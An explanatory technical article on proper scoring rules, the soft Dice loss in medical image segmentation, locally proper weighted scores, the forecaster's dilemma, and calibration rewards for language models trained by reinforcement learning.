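# Training classifiers on losses that score only some classes: proper scoring rules, Dice losses and safety-critical prediction

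## What a loss asks a model to predict

Image segmentation is the task of marking which pixels in an image belong to a structure of interest and which belong to the background. Suppose a pixel on the blurred edge of a tumour in a brain scan has a 0.4 probability of being tumour. This means that if ten radiologists outlined the tumour, about four would include the pixel. *Using Soft Labels to Model Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2021) obtains such probabilities by averaging the masks that several annotators drew on the same image.

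A segmentation network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The number it learns to output depends on the loss function, the formula that turns a prediction and an annotation into a penalty. Suppose a pixel has a 40% chance of being labelled positive. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the best output is 0.4. Nordström, Maki and colleagues prove in *Noisy Image Segmentation With Soft-Dice* (2023) that under the soft Dice loss, which is popular in medical imaging, the best output is either 0 or 1 (ties aside), depending on the rest of the image.

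*Beyond scalar losses* (Lux, Berger and colleagues, 2026) gives tumour resection margins and radiotherapy target volumes as examples of where the difference matters in practice. With trustworthy probabilities, a clinician can move the outline outwards to catch more tumour while including some healthy tissue, but a map of zeros and ones leaves almost no room for this adjustment.

### Expected loss and proper scoring rules

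Training adjusts a network's parameters so that its average loss over annotated examples falls. Write η for the true probability that the pixel is tumour, given everything the network sees, and q for the network's output. Disagreement between annotators counts as part of η. A loss for a yes/no outcome then consists of two functions of q: L₁(q), the penalty when the pixel turns out to be tumour, and L₀(q), the penalty when it does not. These are the loss components. Weighting each by the chance that it applies gives the expected loss:

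R(η, q) = η L₁(q) + (1 − η) L₀(q)

Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, build their theory on this decomposition. They call the two components "partial losses", but the term does not mean that a class is left unscored.

The population optimum is the prediction with the lowest expected loss, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give every input its own value. No real network reaches it exactly. Two losses with the same population optimum can behave differently on a few hundred scans, as Waghmare and Ziegel note in their review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). But if the population optimum is the wrong number, more data will not help.

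A loss is a proper scoring rule if forecasting the true probability minimises the expected loss, whatever that probability is. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected loss. The idea comes from weather forecasting. Waghmare and Ziegel write that Brier, in 1950, looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". McCarthy stated the property in its modern form in 1956. Some of the literature flips the sign and maximises the score as a reward, which is equivalent.

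Two losses pass the test in a few lines. The log loss has components L₁(q) = −log q and L₀(q) = −log(1 − q). Differentiating its expected value with respect to q gives

dR/dq = −η/q + (1 − η)/(1 − q) = (q − η) / (q(1 − q))

This is negative below η and positive above it, so the expected loss has a single minimum, at q = η. The Brier score, or squared error, has components L₁(q) = (1 − q)² and L₀(q) = q², and its expected value rearranges to

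R(η, q) = (q − η)² + η(1 − η)

The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only at q = η, so both losses are strictly proper. Cross-entropy is the log loss summed or averaged over pixels. Each pixel has its own term, so the expected loss is lowest when every pixel's output equals that pixel's true probability.

Other losses that seem just as sensible do not make the true probability the single best output. The table gives the expected loss for the pixel with η = 0.4, using natural logarithms. Misclassification loss is 1 when the output falls on the wrong side of 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and absolute error is the distance between the output and the outcome.

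| Output q | Log loss | Brier score | Misclassification loss | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Misclassification loss is proper but not strictly so, because 0.4 attains the minimum and so does every other output up to 0.5. A model that minimises it may therefore give an output on the correct side of 0.5 but far from the true probability. Absolute error is not proper. Its expected value increases linearly from q = 0, so the best output for this pixel is 0, as it is for any pixel less likely than not to be tumour. Buja and colleagues give a quick check for smooth losses, which can be proper only if the slopes of the two components, weighted by η and 1 − η, sum to zero at q = η.

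η L₁′(η) + (1 − η) L₀′(η) = 0 for every η

Propriety is a property of a loss, whereas calibration is a property of a trained model. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi et al., 2023) explains calibration with an example: 80% of the cases that a model scores at 0.8 should belong to the class. A model can meet this condition without giving the true probability for each case. If 3% of the pixels in a collection of scans are tumour, a model that outputs 0.03 everywhere is perfectly calibrated but useless. Theorists also use "calibrated" to describe a relation between a loss and a metric. When Nordström and colleagues write that soft Dice is "calibrated to" Dice, they mean that as a model's outputs approach the lowest possible soft Dice loss, the masks produced by thresholding them approach the best possible Dice score. This does not guarantee that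 the outputs are good estimates of probability.

### The Dice score and the soft Dice loss

The Dice score, which Lee Raymond Dice and Thorvald Sørensen devised independently in the 1940s, measures the overlap of two sets. In segmentation the sets are the foreground that the model predicts and the foreground that the annotator drew:

Dice = 2 × overlap / (predicted foreground + true foreground) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

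TP (true positives) is the number of foreground pixels the model found, FP (false positives) is the number of background pixels it labeled as foreground, and FN (false negatives) is the number of foreground pixels it missed. The score runs from 0 to 1, and for yes/no classification it equals the F1 score. The formula has no term for background pixels the model labeled correctly.

Ten pixels are enough to see the consequences. The first three are tumour.

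| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model output | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |

Cutting the outputs at 0.5 gives a mask of pixels 2, 3 and 4, with two hits, one false alarm and one miss. The Dice score is 4/6, or 0.67, and the accuracy is 80%. If these ten pixels are surrounded by 990 background pixels that the model also gets right, accuracy rises to 99.8% while the Dice score stays at 0.67. Adding pixel 5 to the mask, a second false alarm, lowers the Dice score to 4/7, or 0.57. A model that marks nothing would have 99.7% accuracy on the thousand pixels and a Dice score of zero. *Sharing Knowledge without Sharing Data* (2025) highlights this behaviour in its account of the metric.

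The Dice score also depends on which class counts as foreground. Reinke and colleagues place Dice among the per-class metrics, which treat one class as positive and all others as negative. If the background were the positive class, the original ten-pixel mask would score 12/14, or 0.86.

Gradient descent cannot work on the Dice score directly, because a small change in an output usually leaves the thresholded mask as it was. The soft Dice loss puts the outputs themselves in place of the mask:

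soft Dice loss = 1 − 2 Σ pᵢyᵢ / (Σ pᵢ + Σ yᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the output for pixel i and yᵢ is its annotation, 1 or 0. For the ten pixels, the numerator is 2 × (0.3 + 0.9 + 0.9) = 4.2, the denominator is 3 + 3 = 6, and the loss is 0.30. A background pixel has yᵢ = 0, so it adds nothing to the numerator, but its output is included in the denominator. Raising the output for background pixel 5 from 0.3 to 0.8 increases the loss to 0.35, and lowering it to 0 reduces the loss to 0.26. Once a background pixel's output is 0, it can't reduce the loss any further, and adding any number of such pixels leaves the loss unchanged.

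Summed cross-entropy, like the Dice loss, adds no penalty for a background pixel with an output of exactly 0. The two losses differ in how they combine pixels. Cross-entropy adds up a separate penalty for each pixel. The Dice loss divides one total by another, so the penalty for a false positive depends on how much foreground the image contains and how much of it the model has already found. *On the Optimal Combination of Cross-Entropy and Soft Dice Losses* (2022) therefore describes the Dice loss as defined on images rather than pixels, and notes that it degenerates when an image has no foreground. Some implementations square the terms in the denominator, and many add a small constant to the numerator and denominator so that an empty image does not cause a division by zero.

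The Dice loss was originally used to deal with rare foreground. *V-Net* (Milletari, Navab and Ahmadi, 2016) trained a network to outline the prostate in MRI volumes, and reported that when the anatomy fills only a small part of a scan, training often gets stuck at predictions strongly biased towards background. Earlier work had countered this by giving foreground pixels extra weight, which the Dice loss made unnecessary. After training on 50 volumes, the network was tested on 30 whose annotations the competition organisers kept secret. It reached an average Dice score of 0.869, against 0.739 for the same network trained with a logistic loss. That comparison favours the Dice loss, which trains the network on the same measure used to score it. But the average Hausdorff distance, roughly the largest gap between the predicted and annotated outlines, was also lower with the Dice loss, at 5.71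 millimetres against 10.55, and neither network was trained on that measure.

The other reason is that medical image segmentation is usually evaluated with the Dice score or the closely related Jaccard index. *Optimization for Medical Image Segmentation* (2020) found 103 papers on learning-based segmentation in the 2018 proceedings of MICCAI, a leading medical imaging conference. Of these, 96 used one of those metrics, but only 28 reported training on soft Dice or a similar loss. Training on such losses has since become common. Lux and colleagues describe Dice-type losses as the "de facto standard" where the classes are highly imbalanced, and nnU-Net, a popular segmentation framework, by default minimises the sum of a Dice loss and cross-entropy, as *Self-Supervised Multi-Stage Domain Unlearning for White-Matter Lesion Segmentation* (2026) describes for its own baseline.

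### What a partial loss leaves out

A partial loss leaves some classes, outputs or examples unscored. Which of these it leaves out matters a lot. For example, a network might have three output channels, giving the probabilities of tumour, oedema (swelling around the tumour) and healthy tissue.

A loss can score only the examples of some classes, such as tumour pixels. The log loss is then −log q on tumour pixels, where q is the predicted probability of tumour, and zero on all other pixels. A network that outputs 1 for tumour on every pixel therefore gets a loss of zero.

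Scoring only the tumour channel, but on every pixel, is a much milder omission. Suppose the true probabilities at some pixel are 0.4 for tumour, 0.25 for oedema and 0.35 for healthy tissue. For a predicted tumour probability q, the Brier score on the tumour channel has expected value (q − 0.4)² + 0.24, so its optimum is still 0.4, as in the yes/no case. The network recovers the probability of tumour because the loss penalises high outputs on pixels without tumour as well as low outputs on pixels with it. But the loss does not depend on how the remaining probability is split between oedema and healthy tissue, so a forecast of 0.4, 0.6 and 0 has the same expected loss as the true probabilities. As a score for all three probabilities, it is therefore proper but not strictly proper.

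Labels can also leave out some classes. For example, annotators of abdominal scans may have outlined the liver but not the kidneys. Software that treats unlabeled pixels as background will then train the network to classify kidneys as background. Correcting this requires assumptions about the missing labels, and the choice of which channels to score can't provide them.

The soft Dice loss for a single structure scores one channel on every pixel, as the one-channel Brier score does, but its ratio makes it improper. Absolute error is also improper, even though it scores both classes. Knowing whether a loss is partial is therefore not enough to tell whether it is proper.

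### Probability, mask, volume or decision

An improper loss can still be suitable, because users don't always need a probability. Suppose the blurred edge of a tumour consists of 100 pixels, each with a 0.4 probability of being tumour.

Suppose each of 100 pixels at a tumour's edge has a 0.4 probability of being tumour. If the target is a probability, the model should output 0.4 for each pixel. If the target is a mask, the model must include or exclude each pixel, and the best choice depends on how the mask is scored. Excluding all 100 gives the highest expected accuracy, but including them all may give a higher Dice score. *Marginal Thresholding in Noisy Image Segmentation* (2023) describes the soft Dice optimum as the cross-entropy optimum cut at a threshold that isn't known in advance. If the target is the tumour's volume, the edge should contribute 40 pixels on average, whereas the two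 masks would contribute 0 and 100. If the target is a decision about whether to treat the tissue, the best choice also depends on how harmful each mistake is. When missing tumour is four times as bad as treating healthy tissue, treatment is the better choice at any probability above 0.2.

True probabilities also serve the other purposes. Summing them gives the expected volume, and thresholding them at a suitable level gives a mask or a decision, but a probability such as 0.4 can't be recovered from the mask.

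Good results on one target are also weak evidence of good results on another. Reinke and colleagues show predicted objects that have exactly the right volume but do not touch the true object, so the volume error and the Dice score are both zero. They list volume, confidence, unequal severity of errors and cost-benefit analysis as separate interests that a metric may fail to reflect. Their survey of 138 image analysis competitions held between 2018 and 2022 suggests that organisers often give little thought to choosing metrics, since in 24% of the competitions they based the choice on common practice.

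In *Optimization with soft Dice can lead to a volumetric bias*, Bertels, Robben and colleagues (2019) favour cross-entropy when volumes matter and uncertainty is high or unknown, such as when a model uses a pre-treatment scan to predict how much brain tissue a stroke will destroy. When the outline is clear from the images, they consider soft Dice defensible because it gives higher Dice scores.

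## Checking whether a loss restricted to some classes is still proper

Someone training a tumour detector may want a loss that scores only the tumour pixels, because they care much more about missed tumour than about false alarms. With two classes, such a loss is proper only if it is the same for every forecast. With three or more classes, a loss can concentrate on the classes of interest and still recover their true probabilities, but it must also score the cases in which none of them occurs.

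### Two classes

Take a loss that charges L₁(q) when a pixel turns out to be tumour and a fixed amount c when it does not. Its expected value is

R(η, q) = η L₁(q) + (1 − η) c

The second term does not depend on the forecast q, so the best forecast is whichever q makes L₁ smallest. That q is the same for a pixel with a 1% chance of being tumour and for one with a 99% chance. A proper loss needs a minimum at 0.01 for the first pixel and at 0.99 for the second, so L₁ must take its lowest value at both. The same goes for every other probability between 0 and 1, so L₁ is constant as well. The one exception is q = 0, where L₁ may be higher, so the only error the loss can penalise is giving tumour zero probability when it occurs. The same argument, with the classes swapped, applies to a loss that scores only background.

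Buja and colleagues describe more exactly how the two loss components depend on each other. If both are smooth, the loss is proper only if a single function ω(q), never negative, gives both slopes:

L₁′(q) = −(1 − q) ω(q) and L₀′(q) = q ω(q)

Substituting these into the expected loss gives

dR/dq = (q − η) ω(q)

Wherever ω is positive, the expected loss therefore falls until q reaches the true probability η and rises afterwards. If ω were negative somewhere, moving q away from η would lower the expected loss there. The loss is strictly proper when ω is positive almost everywhere. If L₀ is constant, its slope is zero, so ω is zero and L₁ is constant too.

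The equations also imply that the loss for tumour pixels determines the loss for background pixels, up to an added constant. If the tumour loss is −log q, its slope is −1/q, so ω(q) must be 1/(q(1 − q)). The background loss must then have slope 1/(1 − q), which makes it −log(1 − q), and the two together are ordinary cross-entropy. Similarly, a tumour loss of (1 − q)² requires a background loss of q², which gives the Brier score.

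The loss does not have to be smooth, because Buja and colleagues show that proper losses, including those with jumps, are mixtures of threshold losses. The threshold loss at c is 1 − c for a positive case with a forecast at or below c, c for a negative case with a forecast above c, and 0 otherwise. Misclassification loss puts all its weight on the threshold 0.5, while the Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Every threshold loss penalizes both kinds of mistake, so no mixture of them can penalize only one.

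The log loss on tumour pixels alone is zero for a network that outputs 1 everywhere. If a pixel has probability η of being tumour and the network outputs q, the expected loss is −η log q. Its slope is −η/q, so raising q lowers the loss whenever η is above zero. The best output is therefore 1, even for a pixel with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being tumour. A network trained this way will drift towards labelling every pixel as tumour, and the training curve won't show the problem because the loss keeps falling. Keeping the background pixels but giving tumour a very large weight also pushes the best output towards 1, but not all the way.

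### Multiplying, conditioning and censoring

Scoring every class with a strictly proper loss puts the true forecast first, but it can rank two imperfect forecasts by their accuracy on classes that nobody cares about. *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (De Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2026), which addresses comparisons of forecasts when some outcomes matter more than others, gives a simple example. A vase holds one silver ball, two orange and three blue, and Jim wins a car if he draws the silver one. Jim believes the vase holds one silver, four orange and one blue, while his friend Pam believes it holds two silver, one orange and three blue. Jim is exactly right about his chance of winning, and Pam's estimate is double the true value. Yet Pam's expected log loss is lower by about 0.20, because she is right about the blue balls, which are the most common.

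There are three obvious ways to restrict the log loss to the classes of interest. Suppose a pixel has true probabilities of 0.02 for tumour, 0.08 for oedema and 0.90 for healthy tissue, and tumour and oedema are the classes of interest. The corresponding forecast probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃.

Multiplying keeps the log loss on tumour and oedema pixels and sets it to zero on healthy ones, so the expected loss is −0.02 log p₁ − 0.08 log p₂. Assigning probability to healthy tissue doesn't reduce this loss, so the optimum assigns it none and divides all the probability between the other two classes in the ratio 0.02 to 0.08, which gives (0.2, 0.8, 0).

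Conditioning also sets the loss to zero on healthy pixels, but first rescales the forecast so that the probabilities of the classes of interest sum to one. The loss is then −log(p₁/(p₁ + p₂)) on a tumour pixel and −log(p₂/(p₁ + p₂)) on an oedema pixel. Any forecast with tumour and oedema in the ratio 1:4 minimises the expected loss.

Censoring merges all other classes into one outcome, "other", and scores that too. The loss is −log p₁ for a tumour pixel, −log p₂ for an oedema pixel and −log(1 − p₁ − p₂) for any other pixel. This is the ordinary log loss for the merged problem, so its only optimum is p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.08.

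The table gives the expected loss of five forecasts for this pixel.

| Forecast (tumour, oedema, healthy) | Multiplied | Conditioned | Censored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.08, 0.90 (true) | 0.280 | 0.050 | 0.375 |
| 0.20, 0.80, 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 | infinite |
| 0.10, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.119 | 0.050 | 0.743 |
| 0.002, 0.008, 0.99 | 0.511 | 0.050 | 0.520 |
| 0.08, 0.02, 0.90 | 0.363 | 0.133 | 0.458 |

On a pixel that is 90% likely to be healthy, the multiplied loss is more than five times as high for the true forecast as for one that rules out healthy tissue. The conditioned loss penalises the last forecast, which swaps the probabilities of tumour and oedema. But it gives the true forecast the same score as one that assigns each of them a tenth of its true probability, which is a serious flaw when the model is meant to raise alarms.

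Multiplying any proper scoring rule by a weight makes it improper, unless the weight is the same for every outcome. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) shows that the optimal forecast under the weighted score is the true distribution multiplied by the weight and rescaled to sum to one. This is because leaving the healthy pixels out of the loss has the same effect as training on a population without any. In that population, 20% of pixels are tumour and 80% are oedema, and a proper loss recovers those figures, which are wrong for the full population that includes healthy pixels.

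### Locally proper rules

These restricted losses cannot be strictly proper in the ordinary sense when several classes lie outside the region of interest, because they are meant to ignore differences among those classes. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (Holzmann and Klar, 2017) therefore defines weaker properties. It gives each outcome a weight between 0 and 1, and the region of interest is the set of outcomes with positive weight.

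A rule is localising if two forecasts that agree inside the region get the same score whatever the outcome. A proper localising rule is strictly locally proper if a forecast attains the lowest expected score only when it matches the true probabilities throughout the region. It is proportionally locally proper if a forecast attains the lowest expected score exactly when its probabilities in the region are a constant multiple of the true ones. In the example, the multiplied log loss is localising but improper, the conditioned one is proportionally locally proper and the censored one is strictly locally proper.

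Holzmann and Klar's first theorem covers conditioning. Applying any strictly proper rule to the rescaled forecast and multiplying by the weight gives a proportionally locally proper rule. They find it remarkable that the conditioned log loss does not depend on the total probability of the region, since computing the loss requires it. But no rule with a fixed score outside the region could do better, by the argument used for two classes. Pixels with probabilities (0.02, 0.08, 0.90) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) would have the same best forecasts under the conditioned log loss.

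They prove in their second theorem that adding a strictly proper score for the yes/no question "did the outcome fall in the region?" makes the conditioned rule strictly locally proper. When both parts use the log loss, their sum is exactly the censored log loss. For the example pixel, the conditioned part contributes 0.050 and the yes/no part 0.325, which add up to the 0.375 in the table.

The added part can be very simple. One version, which Holzmann and Klar take from earlier work by Pelenis, keeps the multiplied log loss and adds a charge of p₁ + p₂ on every pixel, whatever its label. The expected loss is then, up to a constant,

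−0.02 log p₁ − 0.08 log p₂ + p₁ + p₂

Setting the slopes to zero gives p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.08. Penalizing the predicted probability on healthy pixels as well is enough to prevent the exaggeration.

De Punder and colleagues obtain strict local propriety more directly, by censoring the forecast and the outcome and then applying the user's original scoring rule. They prove in their main theorem that if the original rule is strictly proper for the merged outcomes, the censored rule is strictly locally proper. A forecast's excess score, the amount by which its expected score exceeds the minimum, is also the same as under the original rule in the merged problem. Holzmann and Klar's sum generally lacks this second property because it combines two scores that may be on different scales. For example, if a forecast has the right ratios inside the region, its excess score depends entirely on the yes/no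 rule the user added. The two constructions agree for the log loss when both parts of the sum use it.

In the vase example, censoring merges orange and blue into "other". Jim's forecast is then exactly right and Pam's is not, so Jim ranks first. Conditioning would be useless here because, with only one outcome of interest, the rescaled forecast is always 1.

Some scores depend on the distance between forecast and outcome, so "other" must be given a location. One example is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for the question "is the outcome at or below z?" over all values of z. A second theorem by de Punder and colleagues allows the merged outcomes to be placed at a chosen point, such as the threshold of the region, provided that every forecast gives that exact point zero probability. When the region is everything above one threshold, the resulting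 score is the threshold-weighted CRPS, an established score that counts only values of z in the region. When the region is an interval, such as a safe range for blood sugar, the two scores differ. Allen and colleagues explain that the threshold-weighted CRPS is then not localising, because it still separates outcomes below the interval from outcomes above it. That may well be an advantage if low and high values are dangerous in different ways, and de Punder and colleagues accept that such scores can have merits.

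Censoring leaves only the split of the remaining probability among the merged classes unidentified, as happens when a loss scores only the tumour channel. If just one class lies outside the region, its probability is whatever remains. When there are several, the gradient reaches their channels only through their sum, so training does not favour the correct split. This is harmless as long as no later decision uses those channels. Labels are also merged in datasets where annotators outlined only some structures, though there the annotations force the merger.

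### Judging forecasts only after disasters

The multiplied loss resembles the way people judge forecasts. After an earthquake, a financial crash or a missed diagnosis, they ask who predicted it and tend to ignore the days when nothing happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) mentions the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter in 2012, and the Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later. If evaluators look only at cases where a catastrophe occurred, always predicting catastrophe becomes a good strategy, which the paper calls the forecaster's dilemma.

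They demonstrate this with a simulation of 10,000 observations. Each observation is the sum of a predictable part, with variance 1/3, and unpredictable noise, with variance 2/3. The "perfect" forecaster knows the predictable part. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the overall distribution. The "extremist" also knows the predictable part but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The table gives their average scores (lower is better). The top 5% are the observations above 1.64.

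| Forecaster | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, top 5% | Log loss, all cases | Log loss, top 5% | Censored log loss, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.164 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.204 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 5.90 | 1.88 | 2.205 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster when all cases are scored, but scores best under both measures when only the top 5% are counted. Observations get into the top 5% largely because their noise happened to be positive, so honest forecasts for them will almost always look too low. The censored log loss, with the region set to everything above 1.64, concentrates on the same extreme values but still ranks the perfect forecaster first, because it also scores the other 95% of cases, where the extremist keeps giving high probabilities to extreme values that do not occur.

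The effect shrinks as the outcome becomes more predictable. When Lerch and colleagues made the noise small, the perfect forecaster also scored best on the extreme cases. Judging a model only on positive cases is therefore most misleading when the inputs leave the outcome uncertain, which is also when probabilities are most useful.

Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in real data when they compared four models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. For growth one quarter ahead, a model whose parameters could drift over time had a better average CRPS than a simpler model with fixed parameters, at 0.292 against 0.330. When they kept only the quarters with growth below 0.1%, about a tenth of the data, the simpler model scored slightly better, at 0.654 against 0.659. Its lead was larger four quarters ahead, at 0.870 against 0.970. For inflation, the restricted evaluation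 absurdly made all four models appear to predict the extreme quarters better from a year away than from within the quarter itself. Under the threshold-weighted CRPS, the model with drifting parameters was again ahead for growth at both horizons.

It is less clear how much such weighted scores add to ordinary ones. In several simulated comparisons, Lerch and colleagues found that statistical tests based on weighted scores were no better overall at identifying the better forecast than tests based on the plain log loss. They also found a problem at very high thresholds. If no observation in the test set exceeds the threshold, the weighted score depends only on how much probability each forecast assigned above it, and the forecast that assigned the least scores best. A safety test set with no disasters would therefore favour the model that assigns them the lowest probability, even if that probability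 is too low.

Holzmann and Klar reply that these simulations did not test what weighted scores are for. In one of them, all the competing forecasts were correct outside the region, so ignoring the rest of the distribution could not help. Weighted scores should help when a forecast is good inside the region and poor outside it, as Jim's is. De Punder and colleagues show theoretically that when two hypotheses specify the probabilities only inside the region, the test based on the censored likelihood ratio is the most powerful available, and the one based on the conditioned likelihood is not. The two positions are compatible, because a weighted score helps when the user has no interest in the rest of the distribution but cannot make up for a lack of observations in the region.

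A simpler remedy for checking calibration is to group cases by what the model predicted, never by what happened, as Tichy (2023) recommends in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*. A well-calibrated model might give 900 patients a 10% risk of a complication and another 100 patients a 60% risk. About 90 patients in the first group and 60 in the second will have the complication. An investigator who looks only at those 150 patients will find an average forecast of 30% and may conclude that the model badly underestimates risk. Grouping by forecast shows that the model is well calibrated, since about 10% of the first group and 60% of the second had the complication.

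Tichy derives the general point with a supermarket that predicts daily sales of some 10,000 items. If the forecasts are calibrated, items with a forecast of five sell five on average, by definition. But items that sold five need not have had an average forecast of five, because that average depends, through Bayes' rule, on how common fast-selling and slow-selling items are in the whole assortment. This is clearest for items that sold nothing. They all had forecasts above zero, so they all look over-predicted, however good the model is.

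Lerch and colleagues noted before 2023 that grouping by forecast is sound, and Tichy turns this into a procedure that evaluators can follow. The procedure has two limits. Calibrated forecasts can still be useless, so evaluators also need a proper score over all cases. The groups must be large enough. At a predicted risk of 0.1%, a group of 1,000 patients is expected to have only one event, which is too few to tell 0.1% from 0.3%.

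### A language model rewarded only for correct answers

A training criterion can also score every example but leave one of the model's outputs unscored. Developers often train language models to reason by reinforcement learning, rewarding a correct answer with 1 and any other response with 0. If the model also states its confidence, that number has no effect on the reward. A lucky guess receives the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a wrong answer receives the same reward as declining to answer.

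Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier term. If the model gives an answer with stated confidence q, the reward is

1 − (q − 1)² if the answer is correct, and −q² if it is wrong

For an answer with probability p of being correct and stated confidence q, the expected reward simplifies to p² − (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q = p, and the first grows with p. The best policy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be correct and state its true probability of being correct, which is the main theorem of Damani and colleagues.

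Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence. Replacing the Brier term with the log loss can also favor wrong answers. If an answer has a 50% chance of being correct and the model reports 50% confidence, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. The wrong answer has the higher expected reward whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct. The log loss is strictly proper for the confidence, but its penalty for uncertainty can outweigh the reward for a correct answer. Damani and colleagues show that bounded proper scores, suitably scaled, avoid this problem.

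They tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One experiment used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset where answering requires combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then tested the trained models on these questions and on six other datasets. The table shows the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers sorted by stated confidence. This groups answers by forecast, as Tichy recommends. In the third row, the confidence comes from a second model trained on the first one's answers.

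| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness reward plus Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the correctness reward, the model was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, which is the gap we would expect if its confidence were close to 100% on every answer. Its confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. With the Brier term, accuracy fell by about one percentage point and calibration error fell to 0.03.

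Part of the improvement could have come from the prompt, which instructed the model trained with the Brier term to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence. When Damani and colleagues gave the same prompt to the model trained on correctness alone, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the reasoning step from the model trained with the Brier term raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the gain therefore came from scoring the confidence during training.

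The evidence is weaker on datasets not used for training. The calibration error there is 0.21, less than half that of the correctness reward, but stated confidence and accuracy still differ by about 21 percentage points on average. In a second experiment, on 15,000 mathematics problems, the Brier term reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate confidence model did equally well and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues also report that the model can still give high confidence to several contradictory answers. The reward scores one answer at a time, so it does not require the confidences for rival answers to add up to at most 1.

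## Finding what the Dice loss rewards

The soft Dice loss divides one total by another, so it has no components L₁ and L₀, and the earlier tests for propriety do not apply to it directly. We can find its optimum by working out how the whole ratio changes when one output changes. The best output for a pixel is 1 if its true probability is above half the best Dice score that any mask could get on that image, and 0 if it is below. The loss therefore suits a user who wants the mask with the highest Dice score, but adding up the classifier's outputs can give a badly wrong volume.

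### The derivative for one pixel

Suppose first that the annotation is certain. Write P for the sum of the outputs, Y for the number of annotated foreground pixels and I for the soft overlap Σ pᵢyᵢ, so that the loss is 1 − 2I/(P + Y). Its derivative with respect to one output is

−2(P + Y − I) / (P + Y)² for a foreground pixel

2I / (P + Y)² for a background pixel

Both formulas contain only totals for the whole image. *On the dice loss gradient and the ways to mimic it* (2023) points out that the gradient therefore takes just two values in any image. In the ten-pixel example, where P = 3, Y = 3 and I = 2.1, these are −0.22 for every tumour pixel and 0.12 for every background pixel. Pixel 1 has an output of 0.3 and pixel 2 has 0.9, yet raising either lowers the loss at the same rate. Under cross-entropy the derivative for a tumour pixel is −1/p, so its magnitude would be three times as large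 for pixel 1 as for pixel 2.

The background value is zero when the prediction misses the tumour completely and largest when the overlap is good, so the loss sometimes penalises false positives more heavily in a good segmentation than in a bad one.

For uncertain labels, replace each annotation yᵢ with the true probability ηᵢ. The soft Dice score, which is one minus the loss, becomes

S = 2 Σ pᵢηᵢ / (Σ pᵢ + Σ ηᵢ)

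and its derivative simplifies to

dS/dpᵢ = 2(ηᵢ − S/2) / (Σ pᵢ + Σ ηᵢ)

The denominator is positive, so raising pᵢ improves the score if ηᵢ is above S/2 and worsens it if ηᵢ is below. Changing pᵢ also changes S, but this cannot reverse the sign of the derivative, because S is a ratio of two linear functions of pᵢ, and such a ratio either rises throughout, falls throughout or stays constant. The best output is therefore 0 or 1, unless ηᵢ is exactly S/2. At the optimum, the threshold is half the best attainable score. The derivative of cross-entropy, by contrast, changes sign at pᵢ = ηᵢ.

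The network computes an unbounded number for each pixel, the logit, and a sigmoid function converts it to an output p between 0 and 1. The loss's derivative with respect to the logit is therefore its derivative with respect to p multiplied by p(1 − p). Lux and colleagues show that when a Dice-trained network is confidently wrong about a pixel, that pixel has almost no effect on training. If a tumour pixel has an output of 0.001, the factor p(1 − p) is about 0.001, whereas the cross-entropy derivative with respect to the logit is −0.999.

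Lux and colleagues also consider pixels that have different labels but that the network cannot tell apart, so they all get the same output. The opposing gradients on that output balance only at 0 or 1, which they describe as independent of the share of these pixels labelled foreground. The two possible end points don't depend on that share, but the direction in which the output moves does. It moves towards 1 if the share is above half the Dice score and towards 0 if the share is below it.

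### The theorems

Nordström and colleagues prove the threshold rule for the whole image at once. Their first theorem gives every minimiser of the soft Dice loss:

- 1 wherever the true probability is above half the best attainable Dice score
- 0 wherever it is below
- any value from 0 to 1 wherever it is exactly equal

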